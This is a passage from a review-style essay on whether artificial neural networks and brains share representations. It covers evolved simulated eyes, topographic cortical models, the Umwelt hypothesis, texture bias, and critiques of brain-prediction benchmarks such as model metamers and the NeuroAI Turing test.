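The second manipulation changed the depth of the cortex. With a bottleneck, a deeper cortex led to a more linear retina, whose output was closer to a weighted sum of the pixels and kept more information about the image. With a shallow cortex, the retina itself began to separate object categories. Without the bottleneck, linearity did not rise steadily with depth, so the effect of depth depended on the bottleneck.

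This predicts that animal species with less visual cortex should have retinas that do more specialised processing. The most common type of ganglion cell in the mouse, about 13% of the total, seems to detect predators overhead, whereas the most common type in primates, about half of the total, is nearly linear. But primates and cats also have strongly nonlinear cells, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a firm comparison would need complete recordings from several species shown the same images.

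*A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (Kotani and Ng, 2024) varied the number of colour receptor types in simulated retinas. The simulated cortex learned only by predicting how optic nerve signals fluctuate as the eye moves. With $N$ receptor types, it developed $N$-dimensional colour vision, and adding a type raised the number of dimensions, as gene therapy has done in squirrel monkeys. $N$ receptor types allow at most $N$ dimensions, so the main finding is that the cortex recovered all of them without being given their number.

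### Evolving a population of eyes

These studies train individual networks rather than evolving a population of animals. The hearing studies add one round of selection among architectures, with no inheritance. *What if Eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the two nested loops that Zador described. In the outer loop, a population of 16 simulated agents evolves for 50 to 100 generations. In the inner loop, each agent learns its task by trial and error for up to a million steps. The genome sets features such as the number of eyes, the receptors in each eye and the size of the neural network, but it contains no connection weights, so every agent learns from scratch.

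Evolution began with agents that had one eye and a single light receptor. In one world they had to move quickly through a maze, and in the other they had to tell food from similar-looking poison. The maze population evolved eight to ten small eyes spread around the body, with four or five receptors each (the paper's text and figure give different counts). The food population evolved two or three forward-facing eyes, each with a 15-by-15 grid of receptors. The first arrangement resembles an insect's compound eye, and the second a pair of camera eyes like ours.

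Since the starting point was the same, the difference must come from the two worlds, but these differ in layout as well as in task. The genome already had separate genes for the number of eyes and the number of receptors per eye, so the simulation shows which of the available designs selection favours. It is less informative about how such designs become available. The 16 agents are not independent trials, because each generation depends on the results of the last.

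In another experiment, the food agents could at first change only the size of their pupils. A smaller pupil sharpens the image but lets in less light, and fitness levelled off when the pupil had shrunk to about 30% of its maximum. From generation 30, Tiwary and colleagues also allowed mutations that let the eye bend light. The first random shapes made vision worse, but later generations evolved focusing lenses and larger pupils, and the best fitness rose from 15 to 25. They report on their project page, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence* (2025), that lenses evolved repeatedly.

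Preventing lenses from evolving can measure how much advantage they give, but it can't test why they evolve, because no lens can appear whatever the cause. If lenses evolve because eyes need more light, they should lose most of their advantage in a world bright enough for a pinhole to admit sufficient light. Populations in darker worlds evolved larger pupils, which is some evidence for this explanation.

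The simulations also showed that enlarging the network that served as an agent's brain stopped improving the agent's performance when its eyes were too coarse. The biologist Lauren Sumner-Rooney, who was not involved in the work, says in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that modelling vision together with learning is closer to real biology than older simulations of vision alone.

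*Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) also uses a simulated eye to reproduce a known evolutionary history. It optimises the eye's colour sensitivities for a task, with a penalty that keeps the changes smooth. The simulation recovers the drop from four types of colour receptor to two in early mammals and the later rise to three in primates. This result makes the proposed evolutionary pressures plausible, but it is easier to make a model fit a known sequence than to predict a new result.

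### Wiring costs and patches in the cortex

The filters in Dobs and colleagues' face network had no positions, so it could not explain why face cells sit together in a patch. Topographic networks give each unit a fixed place on a simulated sheet of cortex. Their designers start from the fact that long connections take up space and energy. The most direct penalty would charge every connection for its strength and length,

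$$C = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them.

Many models instead reward neighbouring units for responding alike. *TopoLM* (2024), which applies the idea to language, describes this as an indirect but efficient way to shorten local wiring. In the version used by *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), training minimises

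$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathrm{SL}_k, \qquad \alpha_k = 0.25,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task and $\mathrm{SL}_k$ is the spatial loss of layer $k$. A common form of the spatial loss is

$$\mathrm{SL} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\!\left(r_{ij},\ \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) \quad \text{over pairs of units},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the responses of two units. The loss is low when nearby units respond alike and distant ones do not.

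Suppose four units sit in a row, one step apart, and two respond only to faces and two only to places. Let $r$ be 1 for pairs of the same kind and 0 for other pairs. The spatial loss is 0.32 in the order face, face, place, place and 1.49 in the order face, place, face, place. Both rows carry the same information, so their task error is the same, but with a weight of 0.25 on the spatial loss, the total loss is 0.29 higher for the alternating row. Training therefore favours patches of similar units. In a real network, the units stay where they are and training changes what they respond to.

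Models from 2020 to 2022 concentrated on high-level visual cortex. In 2020, Hyodong Lee and colleagues reproduced features of the face-processing network in IT, and in 2022, Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut proposed a model that constrained the connections themselves. From 2024, researchers extended the approach to whole networks. Eshed Margalit and colleagues applied a spatial loss to both early and late visual layers. These newer models develop smooth maps of edge orientation in early layers, including the pinwheel patterns found in primary visual cortex, and patches for categories such as faces in late layers.

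Newer models also go beyond vision. *TopoNets* (2025) covers vision and language models. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) places units for vision, hearing and language on one sheet, so the spatial loss also applies between units from different senses. All of these studies train single networks rather than evolving a population under a limit on wiring.

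The clearest test of removing the spatial loss is in *TDSNNs* (2025), which trained spiking networks with and without it. With the loss, preferences for spatial detail and colour changed noticeably more smoothly across the sheet. But a penalty on differences between neighbours would almost certainly make neighbours more alike, and without the penalty a unit's position does not affect its training. The comparison therefore confirms that the method works but is weak evidence that a need to limit wiring shaped the cortex.

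The content of the maps is more informative, because the spatial loss doesn't specify pinwheels or faces. The same loss produces orientation maps in early layers and category patches in late ones, which counts in its favour, although this shows only that these features appear with the loss. Whether the face patches in such networks match those in brains is a separate question. The loss may also do more than rearrange units, since *Beyond topography* (2025) finds that it changes the representations themselves and makes networks more robust.

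Topographic models have a practical use. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* used responses to 4,000 images to match positions in a network to electrode sites in monkey IT, then used the model to guide electrical stimulation that influenced the animals' behavior. This tests whether the model's map is accurate enough to guide stimulation, and a map could pass that test whichever pressure had produced it.

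Other modellers offer a rival explanation, reporting that short-range connections within a layer are enough to produce cortex-like maps. These connections might themselves result from wiring costs, or from the way nerve fibres grow. To separate the two constraints, researchers would need a property of the maps that appears under only one of them.

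## The view that likeness reflects shared circumstances and goals

The studies of hearing, eyes and cortical maps trace particular traits to particular constraints. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers and colleagues extend this reasoning to all similarity between representations. They propose that two systems represent the world similarly to the extent that they developed under overlapping constraints. These constraints include an animal's surroundings, sense organs, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's architecture, training data and objective.

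The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) believed that every creature inhabits a world of its own, which he called its "Umwelt". Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll thought a creature's species, body, behaviour and environment largely determine this world, but that only the creature's own experience reveals it. Bosch and colleagues use the word for whatever a system can sense, understand and act on, so a network can have an Umwelt too. A bee's Umwelt excludes red light but includes ultraviolet, which lets it see features of flowers that are invisible to people.

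On this view, a representation is a compromise, and more detail can make it worse. Processing the whole visual field as sharply as the fovea does would require a brain about ten times larger, which would probably be too slow to help an animal escape a predator. Similarly, a network that distinguishes dog breeds and one that finds tumours detect different features, but neither is a worse model of the world than the other.

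### One cluster or several

Strong universality, as in the Anna Karenina scenario, implies a single cluster of good systems with weaker ones scattered around it. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts several clusters, each suited to different constraints. Differences between clusters should then be systematic and make sense given what each system has to do.

Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so perhaps every animal represents obstacles. They would attribute this to a need that all animals share rather than to a general tendency towards an accurate model of the world. Finding a few dimensions that every network has in common therefore doesn't decide between the two views, which differ on how much is shared and why.

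Philosophical realists judge a model of the world by how well it matches a structure that exists independently of any observer, while pragmatists judge it by whether it captures the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and how it can respond, not the position of every particle. Bosch and colleagues prefer pragmatism because it is closer to what neuroscientists do in practice, but they leave the philosophical debate open.

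### Differences between species and between people

Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. These abilities don't seem to be failed attempts at human perception. But most of these examples concern the information that reaches the animal, and defenders of the Platonic representation hypothesis already accept that systems with different information cannot fully converge. Two species with similar senses and surroundings but different needs would be a better test. Bosch and colleagues say that species from overlapping environments do differ, but they don't analyze an example in detail.

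Differences between people are more useful here because people have much the same senses. Learning to read produces a brain region specialised for written words, and studies report similar effects from childhood experience with Pokémon and from expertise in cars. These differences come from what a person has learned, so they are not random errors.

However, people's brain maps can differ without their representations differing. Petre, Lindquist and Wager compared 414 people in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), using a method from their earlier conference paper, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025). They divided the brain into 518 regions and used fMRI responses to 23 task conditions, including gambling, movement and working memory. For each of 207 pairs of unrelated people, they measured whether the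 same places within a region responded to the same tasks. They also measured, much as in RSA, whether the distances between responses to different tasks were the same in both people.

In higher-order cortex, far from the senses, the maps differed considerably but the distances converged. People used different patterns of activity to encode similar information. But in regions under strong architectural constraints, such as sensory and motor cortex with a lot of myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres), differences between people's maps went with differences in representation.

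A patch of cortex for Pokémon is therefore not enough to show that a person represents the world differently from other people. But both views predict that people's representations will converge, since people share a species and much of their environment. The 23 conditions are also coarse, so two people's brains could both represent gambling as unlike moving a hand and still represent faces quite differently from each other.

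The same team studied 394 twins to find out where the agreement comes from. *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*, an earlier version of the preprint, reports that maps are more heritable than representations, which suggests that learning produces much of the convergence. The difference may be small, because the conference paper put heritability at 0.04 for maps and 0.01 for representations, with overlapping margins of error. That paper also found no effect of a shared early environment, whereas the 2026 preprint describes representations as sensitive to the environment in which people develop.

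### Texture, shape and an infant's view of the world

Networks also differ from people in systematic ways. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may miss that a car and an aeroplane are both large metal vehicles. Bosch and colleagues add that networks vary with their depth and even with their random starting weights. The starting weights are a poor example for their purpose, because they are not a circumstance that a network adapts to. The resulting differences look more like the noise that universalists expect.

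Their best-known example is texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and their co-authors made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. When they gave ResNet-50 a cat with elephant skin, its first answer was "Indian elephant", and "cat" was not among its top three. The usual score for such pictures is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

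where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds 0.90, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

A universalist could see reliance on texture as incomplete learning. On the Umwelt view, it suits a system trained only on sharp photographs, and training on different images should change it. Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested this prediction in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025). (Tim Kietzmann is the senior author of both this paper and the Umwelt paper.) They gathered measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to the age of 25, and degraded the training images to match. The images were blurred, nearly colourless and missing faint details early in training, and improved as the simulated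 age increased. All tests used ordinary images.

To simulate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each image into coarse and fine waves of light and dark and deleted every wave weaker than a threshold

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how fast it falls. A high threshold leaves mostly the large outlines of objects.

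On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Three versions of the infant-like training raised the shape bias to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. Contrast had the largest effect in a comparison that used one network for each condition. Shape bias was 0.41 when only sharpness developed, 0.44 with sharpness and colour, 0.73 with contrast, and 0.85 with all three. It was also lower when the network received the same degradations in random order.

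These results show that the same architecture can score close to either the usual network result or the human one, depending on the images it has seen. The mildest version was more human-like and slightly more accurate than the network with ordinary training, at 65.0%, which fits the idea that reliance on texture was a defect. But the version with a shape bias of 0.83 was about four percentage points less accurate than the ordinarily trained network, as one would expect if a system has to trade one demand against another.

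Infant data determined only part of the training procedure. Lu and colleagues tried many values for $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the pace of development on a smaller dataset, and chose three combinations partly for their shape bias. But they then applied these settings unchanged to larger datasets, and the balanced one also raised shape bias in eight other architectures. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that networks trained on videos without labels became more robust to corrupted images when training imitated infants' colour vision, visual sharpness and smoothly changing scenes.

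### How much of the texture bias is real

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% of its answers correct for shape and 2% for texture gets the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at texture. This matters for Lu and colleagues' result because training that deletes faint detail could easily have that effect. Lu and colleagues partly answer this concern with a test in which their most shape-biased network found 36.2% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network.

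*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. The mixed pictures had texture on the background as well as the object, which pushed networks towards texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid for global shape and a finer one for local shape.

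| Share of accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic network relied mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts, and relied on it much more than people did. Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a redesigned test, in which ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, or roughly no preference. The network does differ from people, but "texture bias" seems to be the wrong name for the difference.

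The correction does not weaken the Umwelt hypothesis much, because the features a network relies on still depend on its circumstances. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on different kinds of image. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. CLIP's close match to people is harder to interpret. Its training set was very large, which fits the idea that representations converge with scale, but its captions also record what people find worth mentioning.

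### Are the tested networks too human?

The problem extends beyond CLIP. Bosch and colleagues argue that nearly all the networks in studies of universality have a human-centred Umwelt. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and named the categories. Even training without labels is tuned for human tasks, and common architectures borrow features of the human visual system, such as its hierarchy. The brain data are also narrow, because participants mostly look passively at still pictures. Researchers may therefore have found one human-like cluster of representations and mistaken it for the only one.

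Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, varying only the training images. They trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter vision network without labels, each on 10 million images. One copy received ordinary human-centred pictures, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. They then measured how well each copy predicted human brain responses to photographs, recorded with fMRI and magnetoencephalography.

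All three networks became more brain-like with training, so some of what they learned carries over between very different kinds of image. But the human-centred network predicted responses best in every brain region studied, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex. This supports the claim that human-centred training contributes to the match, though such training doesn't explain all of it.

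The test favoured the human-centred network because the people in the scanner viewed the kind of picture it had trained on. Raugel and colleagues accept this and suggest recording brain responses to images that are not human-centred. They also can't say whether the advantage comes from simple properties of the pictures, such as typical colours, or from their content. They found that larger networks were slightly more brain-like (an average correlation of 0.107 for the largest of four sizes and 0.096 for the smallest). A universalist can cite this finding, but all four networks had trained on human-centred images.

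### What the hypothesis rules out

Universalists can reply that they claim convergence only in the limit, for systems with enough capacity and data. No bee is near that limit, so its differences from people are not counterexamples. Bosch and colleagues answer that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not develop human representations, because its other constraints would remain. A vast network might contain every Umwelt at once, but they expect only parts of it to resemble any one species. Universalists can also use a claim about the limit to explain the likeness between today's systems only if those systems are already approaching it, so alignment should be rising with capability.

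Another reply is that partial sharing is consistent with both views. If systems converge only as far as their information overlaps, universalists should also expect bees and people to share some representations but not others. Bosch and colleagues object that universality treats all differences as noise, but this objection applies to the strong form of universality, not to this weaker one.

The Umwelt hypothesis has the opposite problem because it can seem to fit any result. One can say that two systems align because their constraints overlapped, or that they don't align because their constraints differed. Photoreceptor systems evolved several times independently, and Bosch and colleagues explain such cases by overlap "on a deeper structural level". Unless researchers measure the overlap separately from the alignment, no finding could count against this explanation.

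A prediction about scale would be easier to refute. Let $A_{\text{same}}(K)$ be the average alignment between networks of capability $K$ that developed under the same constraints, and $A_{\text{diff}}(K)$ the average between networks that developed under different ones. The gap is

$$G(K) = A_{\text{same}}(K) - A_{\text{diff}}(K).$$

Strong universality predicts that the gap $G$ shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that it levels off above zero. If $G$ kept shrinking, that would be evidence against the Umwelt hypothesis.

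Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on the senses and surroundings of other species, including smell and echolocation, and checking which networks cluster with people and which with mice. The most informative test of the gap would give two groups of networks the same scenes through the same simulated eye and vary only their tasks. One group might learn the tasks of a foraging insect and the other those of a primate. Universalists could not then attribute any lasting gap to missing information. Each group would need a wide range of tasks, because the Platonic hypothesis does not cover narrow specialists. The networks would also have to be compared with recordings from the animals, since two separate clusters of networks would not show that the animals' brains differ in the same way.

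## The view that matching brain data is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

Sceptics question the other three views' shared assumption that a high score reveals something about how the brain works. How far the sceptics are right depends on whether a network is meant to predict new responses, to explain the brain as a product of optimisation, or to model the brain's mechanism. A network can predict responses very well and still be a poor model of the mechanism, so evidence against one use may not count against the others.

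### Predicting a brain through the wrong feature

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make the sceptical case at length in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Their main target is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that had ranked over 200 networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Its images vary in category, size, position and background together, and each network's score is an average over all of them, so one cannot tell from the score which image features produced the good predictions. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about what the system uses. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin: a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way.

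An invented example shows how a network that responds to a different feature than the brain does can still match brain data better than one that responds to the same feature. Suppose a site in IT responds only to shape, with +1 for rounded objects and −1 for angular ones. A unit in network A responds only to texture, with +1 for smooth surfaces and −1 for rough ones. A unit in network B responds to shape, as the brain site does, but gets 10% of images wrong. In a set of photographs, half the objects are rounded, half are smooth, and shape and texture agree in 95% of cases. The texture unit then correlates with the brain site at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and explains 0.9² = 81% of its variation. The shape unit correlates at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and explains 64%. Suppose a researcher then makes new images in which every shape appears equally often with every texture.

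| Network | Variation explained, ordinary photographs | Variation explained, shape and texture crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A, uses texture | 81% | 0% |
| B, uses shape with some errors | 64% | 64% |

The benchmark ranks the networks in the wrong order, and the controlled experiment corrects the ranking. RSA gives the same wrong order on the photographs, with the same values of 0.81 and 0.64 when there are many images. Real networks have thousands of units that probably carry both kinds of feature, so the collapse would rarely be this complete.

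Marin Dujmović, a co-author of the article, and colleagues produced a real case by training a network on photographs from a monkey experiment, with a small patch of pixels added to each photograph whose position indicated the object's category. Networks readily learn such shortcuts. In earlier work, networks relied on a single, nearly invisible pixel and ignored the object. When categories that lie far apart in IT also had patches far apart in the image, the network that relied on the patches scored about as high on RSA with IT as a network trained on natural images. Other arrangements of the patches lowered its score. In unpublished work, linear predictivity also rose sharply when the patches were present, wherever they were placed.

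This shows that a network can score well without representing objects as a monkey does. It doesn't show that ordinary networks score well for the same reason, because the researchers chose the patch positions to copy the distances in IT. Bowers and colleagues suggest texture as a natural equivalent of the patches, but later tests by Burgert and colleagues make it doubtful that networks rely on texture as much as people thought in 2022. The patch result mainly weakens scores as evidence of a shared mechanism. A network can still be used to predict brain responses as long as the features stay correlated in the images it is given.

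Other findings that Bowers and colleagues collect do cast doubt on how well networks predict brain data. Brain-Score's comparison with IT rested on five studies, which together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Its two benchmarks for the primary visual cortex (V1) had a correlation of only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on one benchmark, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam compared networks with human fMRI responses to unfamiliar objects and found that no layer of any network had a high RSA score.

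Bowers and colleagues also object to the optimisation explanation because they doubt that evolution optimised human vision for classifying images. This objection applies to accounts that treat object naming as the goal of vision, but it is weaker against a study that links one trait to one task, such as a study linking the inversion effect to telling faces apart.

### The published replies

Several of the replies published in the journal concede the article's point about benchmarks. In *Where do the hypotheses come from?*, Anderson, Storrs and Fleming (2023) agree that even bad models can score highly in constrained settings, but complain that Bowers and colleagues offer few ideas about where good hypotheses would come from. They propose asking how a system could learn about the outside world over evolution and development, and regard networks as one tool for finding out. They therefore defend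 using networks to explain brains in terms of optimisation, while accepting that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a shared mechanism.

Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks often miss known constraints on perception. They would keep deep learning but change the tasks so that networks have to understand scenes or prepare skilled actions. Slagter (2023) wants a larger change because most networks start as blank slates and passively receive images, whereas human perception is active and guided from the top down.

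Controlled experiments also have a problem. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argued in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers often don't know which human functions a model should reproduce, so they can't tell what would falsify it. For example, it is unclear whether a good model of vision should be fooled by illusions.

Networks do pass some controlled tests. The studies of pitch, echoes and inverted faces all manipulated the stimuli and found human-like results. The claim by Bowers and colleagues that networks explain "almost no results from psychological research" therefore looks too strong for perception in general, though they were writing about vision, particularly object recognition. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, networks and people also responded alike when the researchers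 changed the energy of the stimulus. But the paper raises the possibility that the stimulus itself produces this likeness, whatever system processes it, so passing one controlled test doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. Bowers and colleagues would reply that a model gains support by passing many different tests, because fewer wrong models can pass them all.

### Images that only one network recognises

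Benchmarks test networks on existing collections of images. Another approach is to build stimuli that reveal a network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same. In colour vision, metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks, which are pairs of different images or sounds that a network represents in almost the same way.

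They began with a natural image $x_0$ and recorded the activity $f_\ell(x_0)$ at stage $\ell$ of a trained network. They then took an image of random noise and changed its pixels step by step, with the network's weights fixed, to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x_0)\rVert}.$$

In a network without feedback, two images that produce the same activity at one stage also do so at every later stage, so the network gives the same final answer for both. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave the same answer for it as for the original image, and if the activity the two produced matched far more closely than it did for random pairs of natural images.

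People then tried to sort the images into 16 categories. If the network discarded only the information that people discard, they would put its metamers in the same categories as the original images. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, but recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The network itself recognised its metamers as well as the natural images. The same pattern appeared in all ten standard vision networks, including those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction. It also appeared in two speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise to people trying to identify a word.

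Changing the training method had mixed effects. Networks trained without labels produced late metamers that were just as hard to recognise, and so did networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that researchers have altered slightly to fool it, made metamers easier to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Removing aliasing, a sampling error that turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, also made metamers from the middle stages easier to recognise. But in every network tested, late metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

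Other networks couldn't recognise most of the metamers generated from a standard network's late stages either. Across 219 stages of vision networks, people's success at recognising a stage's metamers correlated strongly with other networks' success. Each network therefore seems to have invariances that neither people nor other networks share. This counts against strong universality, at least for networks trained in the usual ways. It is compatible with the universal dimensions that Chen and Bonner found using natural photographs, because a metamer can be very unlike any photograph.

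Scores on brain benchmarks barely reflect the problem. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well the same stage of the network predicted responses in any of four visual areas. Across 17 hearing networks, the equivalent correlation for the auditory cortex as a whole was −0.06.

A network whose metamers from late layers look like noise to people can't fully explain how people recognise objects, so these metamers are direct evidence against it as a mechanism. The network may still predict responses to natural images, because people don't encounter these metamers in daily life. For optimisation explanations, the results show only that training to name objects is not enough to produce human invariances. The benefits of adversarial training and reduced aliasing suggest which constraints might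 be missing.

One objection is that each person might also have private invariances, in which case having them wouldn't set the networks apart from people. Nobody can check this directly, because making metamers requires full access to the system's activity and parameters. Feather and colleagues answer that several changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. *MAME* instead uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues also point out that passing the test would prove little, since a model that simply copied its input would pass.

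### Making models disagree

Metamers test one network at a time. When two networks both fit the available data, the most useful images are those on which they disagree. In 2020, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte generated such "controversial stimuli" for networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs of objects. They altered an image until, for instance, one network classified it with high confidence as a 3 and another as a 7. At least one network must then fail to predict what a person would see. The researchers compared people's judgements of hundreds of these images with each network's classifications.

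The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned the distribution of the images, whereas most recognition networks learn only to label them. No network fully explained the human answers. The method is good at distinguishing models that seem equally good on ordinary images. It also needs no prior idea of which feature matters, which partly answers the question Anderson, Storrs and Fleming raised about hypotheses. But because it compares behaviour, it can reject a proposed mechanism more easily than it can confirm one.

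Carefully chosen natural images can have a similar effect. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* tested networks on images selected to be diagnostic of human judgements, including some that people consistently get wrong. Even a network optimised to resemble people matched their average judgements less well than individual people did. Earlier studies had reported networks that matched human judgements as closely as agreement between people allows. This result suggests that some of those studies used images that were too easy to agree on.

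### Another brain as the standard

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a real brain would get. In 2025 Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, in which a network has to resemble a brain as closely as another brain of the same kind does. If $M$ is the chosen measure, the network passes when

$$M(\text{network},\ \text{brain}_t)\ \ge\ M(\text{brain}_p,\ \text{brain}_t)$$

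on average over pairs of individuals $p$ and $t$. Unlike the noise ceiling, this standard allows for real differences between people's brains, so a network that resembles people in general doesn't have to copy the quirks of one of them.

Whether a network matches a brain depends on how freely the measure lets researchers transform the network's activity before comparing it. Many dissimilar systems will match if very flexible transformations are allowed, but even two real brains may not match if single units must correspond one to one. Imran Thobani and colleagues proposed inter-animal transforms in 2025 to set this limit from data. Researchers find the most restricted set of transformations that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's, and allow only those transformations between the network and the animal. The comparison runs in both directions, unlike ordinary linear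 predictivity.

### Ten people and 47 models

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied the test to 47 vision models and fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. They divided the visual cortex into 19 regions. For each region, they used one set of videos to pick each model's best layer and another to score that layer.

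Höfling and colleagues scored models by linear predictivity. The top model equalled or beat another person's brain in 13 of the 19 regions and reached 79% to 97% of that brain's score in the other six. In one region of the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, a version of CLIP scored 1.33 times as high as another person's brain.

When a network exceeds the human standard, it is probably because noise in the other person's fMRI responses keeps the standard low, not because the network resembles a person more than other people do. In V1, a version of V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, scored 1.10 times the human standard while explaining only 17% of the variation. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the average of the nine other people may be a better target, because it is less noisy and sets a substantially higher standard. With RSA, the networks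 did not reach even the simpler standard. The largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 57% of it in V1.

In most regions, several models also tied for best. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the best one if its average fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten people. The models near the top included V-JEPA 2, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and VGGT, which learns the three-dimensional layout of scenes. If such different objectives lead to the same score, the score is no reason to prefer one of them as an explanation of the brain, and the likelihood ratio from the optimisation argument is close to 1. The scores do separate some models, though, since all 26 networks trained on one collection of indoor scenes did worse than the other 21 models.

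### A region's relations to other regions

Höfling and colleagues then introduced alignment pattern analysis, which uses relations between regions to separate the tied models. They took one person's activity in a region, say V1, and measured its similarity to each of the 19 regions in another person. The resulting list of scores is V1's alignment pattern:

$$\alpha_{\text{V1}} = \big[\,M(\text{V1}_p,\ \text{region 1}_t),\ \ldots,\ M(\text{V1}_p,\ \text{region 19}_t)\,\big].$$

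A model layer's similarities to the same regions also form a pattern. If the layer works like V1, its pattern should correlate with V1's.

In an invented example, V1's scores across four regions, starting with V1 itself, are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. One model scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Both score 0.5 on V1, so a benchmark of V1 scores would rank them equally. But the first model's pattern correlates perfectly with V1's, while the second's correlates at −0.45 because that model resembles later regions about as much as it resembles V1.

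The patterns were stable across people, with RSA-based correlations from 0.68 in V4 to 0.91 in V1. No model matched people's patterns as closely as people matched each other. The models with the highest scores for a region often didn't have the most brain-like patterns, and the V-JEPA 2 models did poorly in most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both measures left far fewer candidates and eliminated V-JEPA 2 for most regions.

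This is strong evidence against treating a saturated score as proof of a shared mechanism. A network layer rich enough to predict V1 and the later areas equally well can't be doing what V1 does, because V1 doesn't contain everything the later areas compute. The analysis also weakens optimisation explanations that rest on benchmark rankings, because changing the criterion changes which objectives rank highest.

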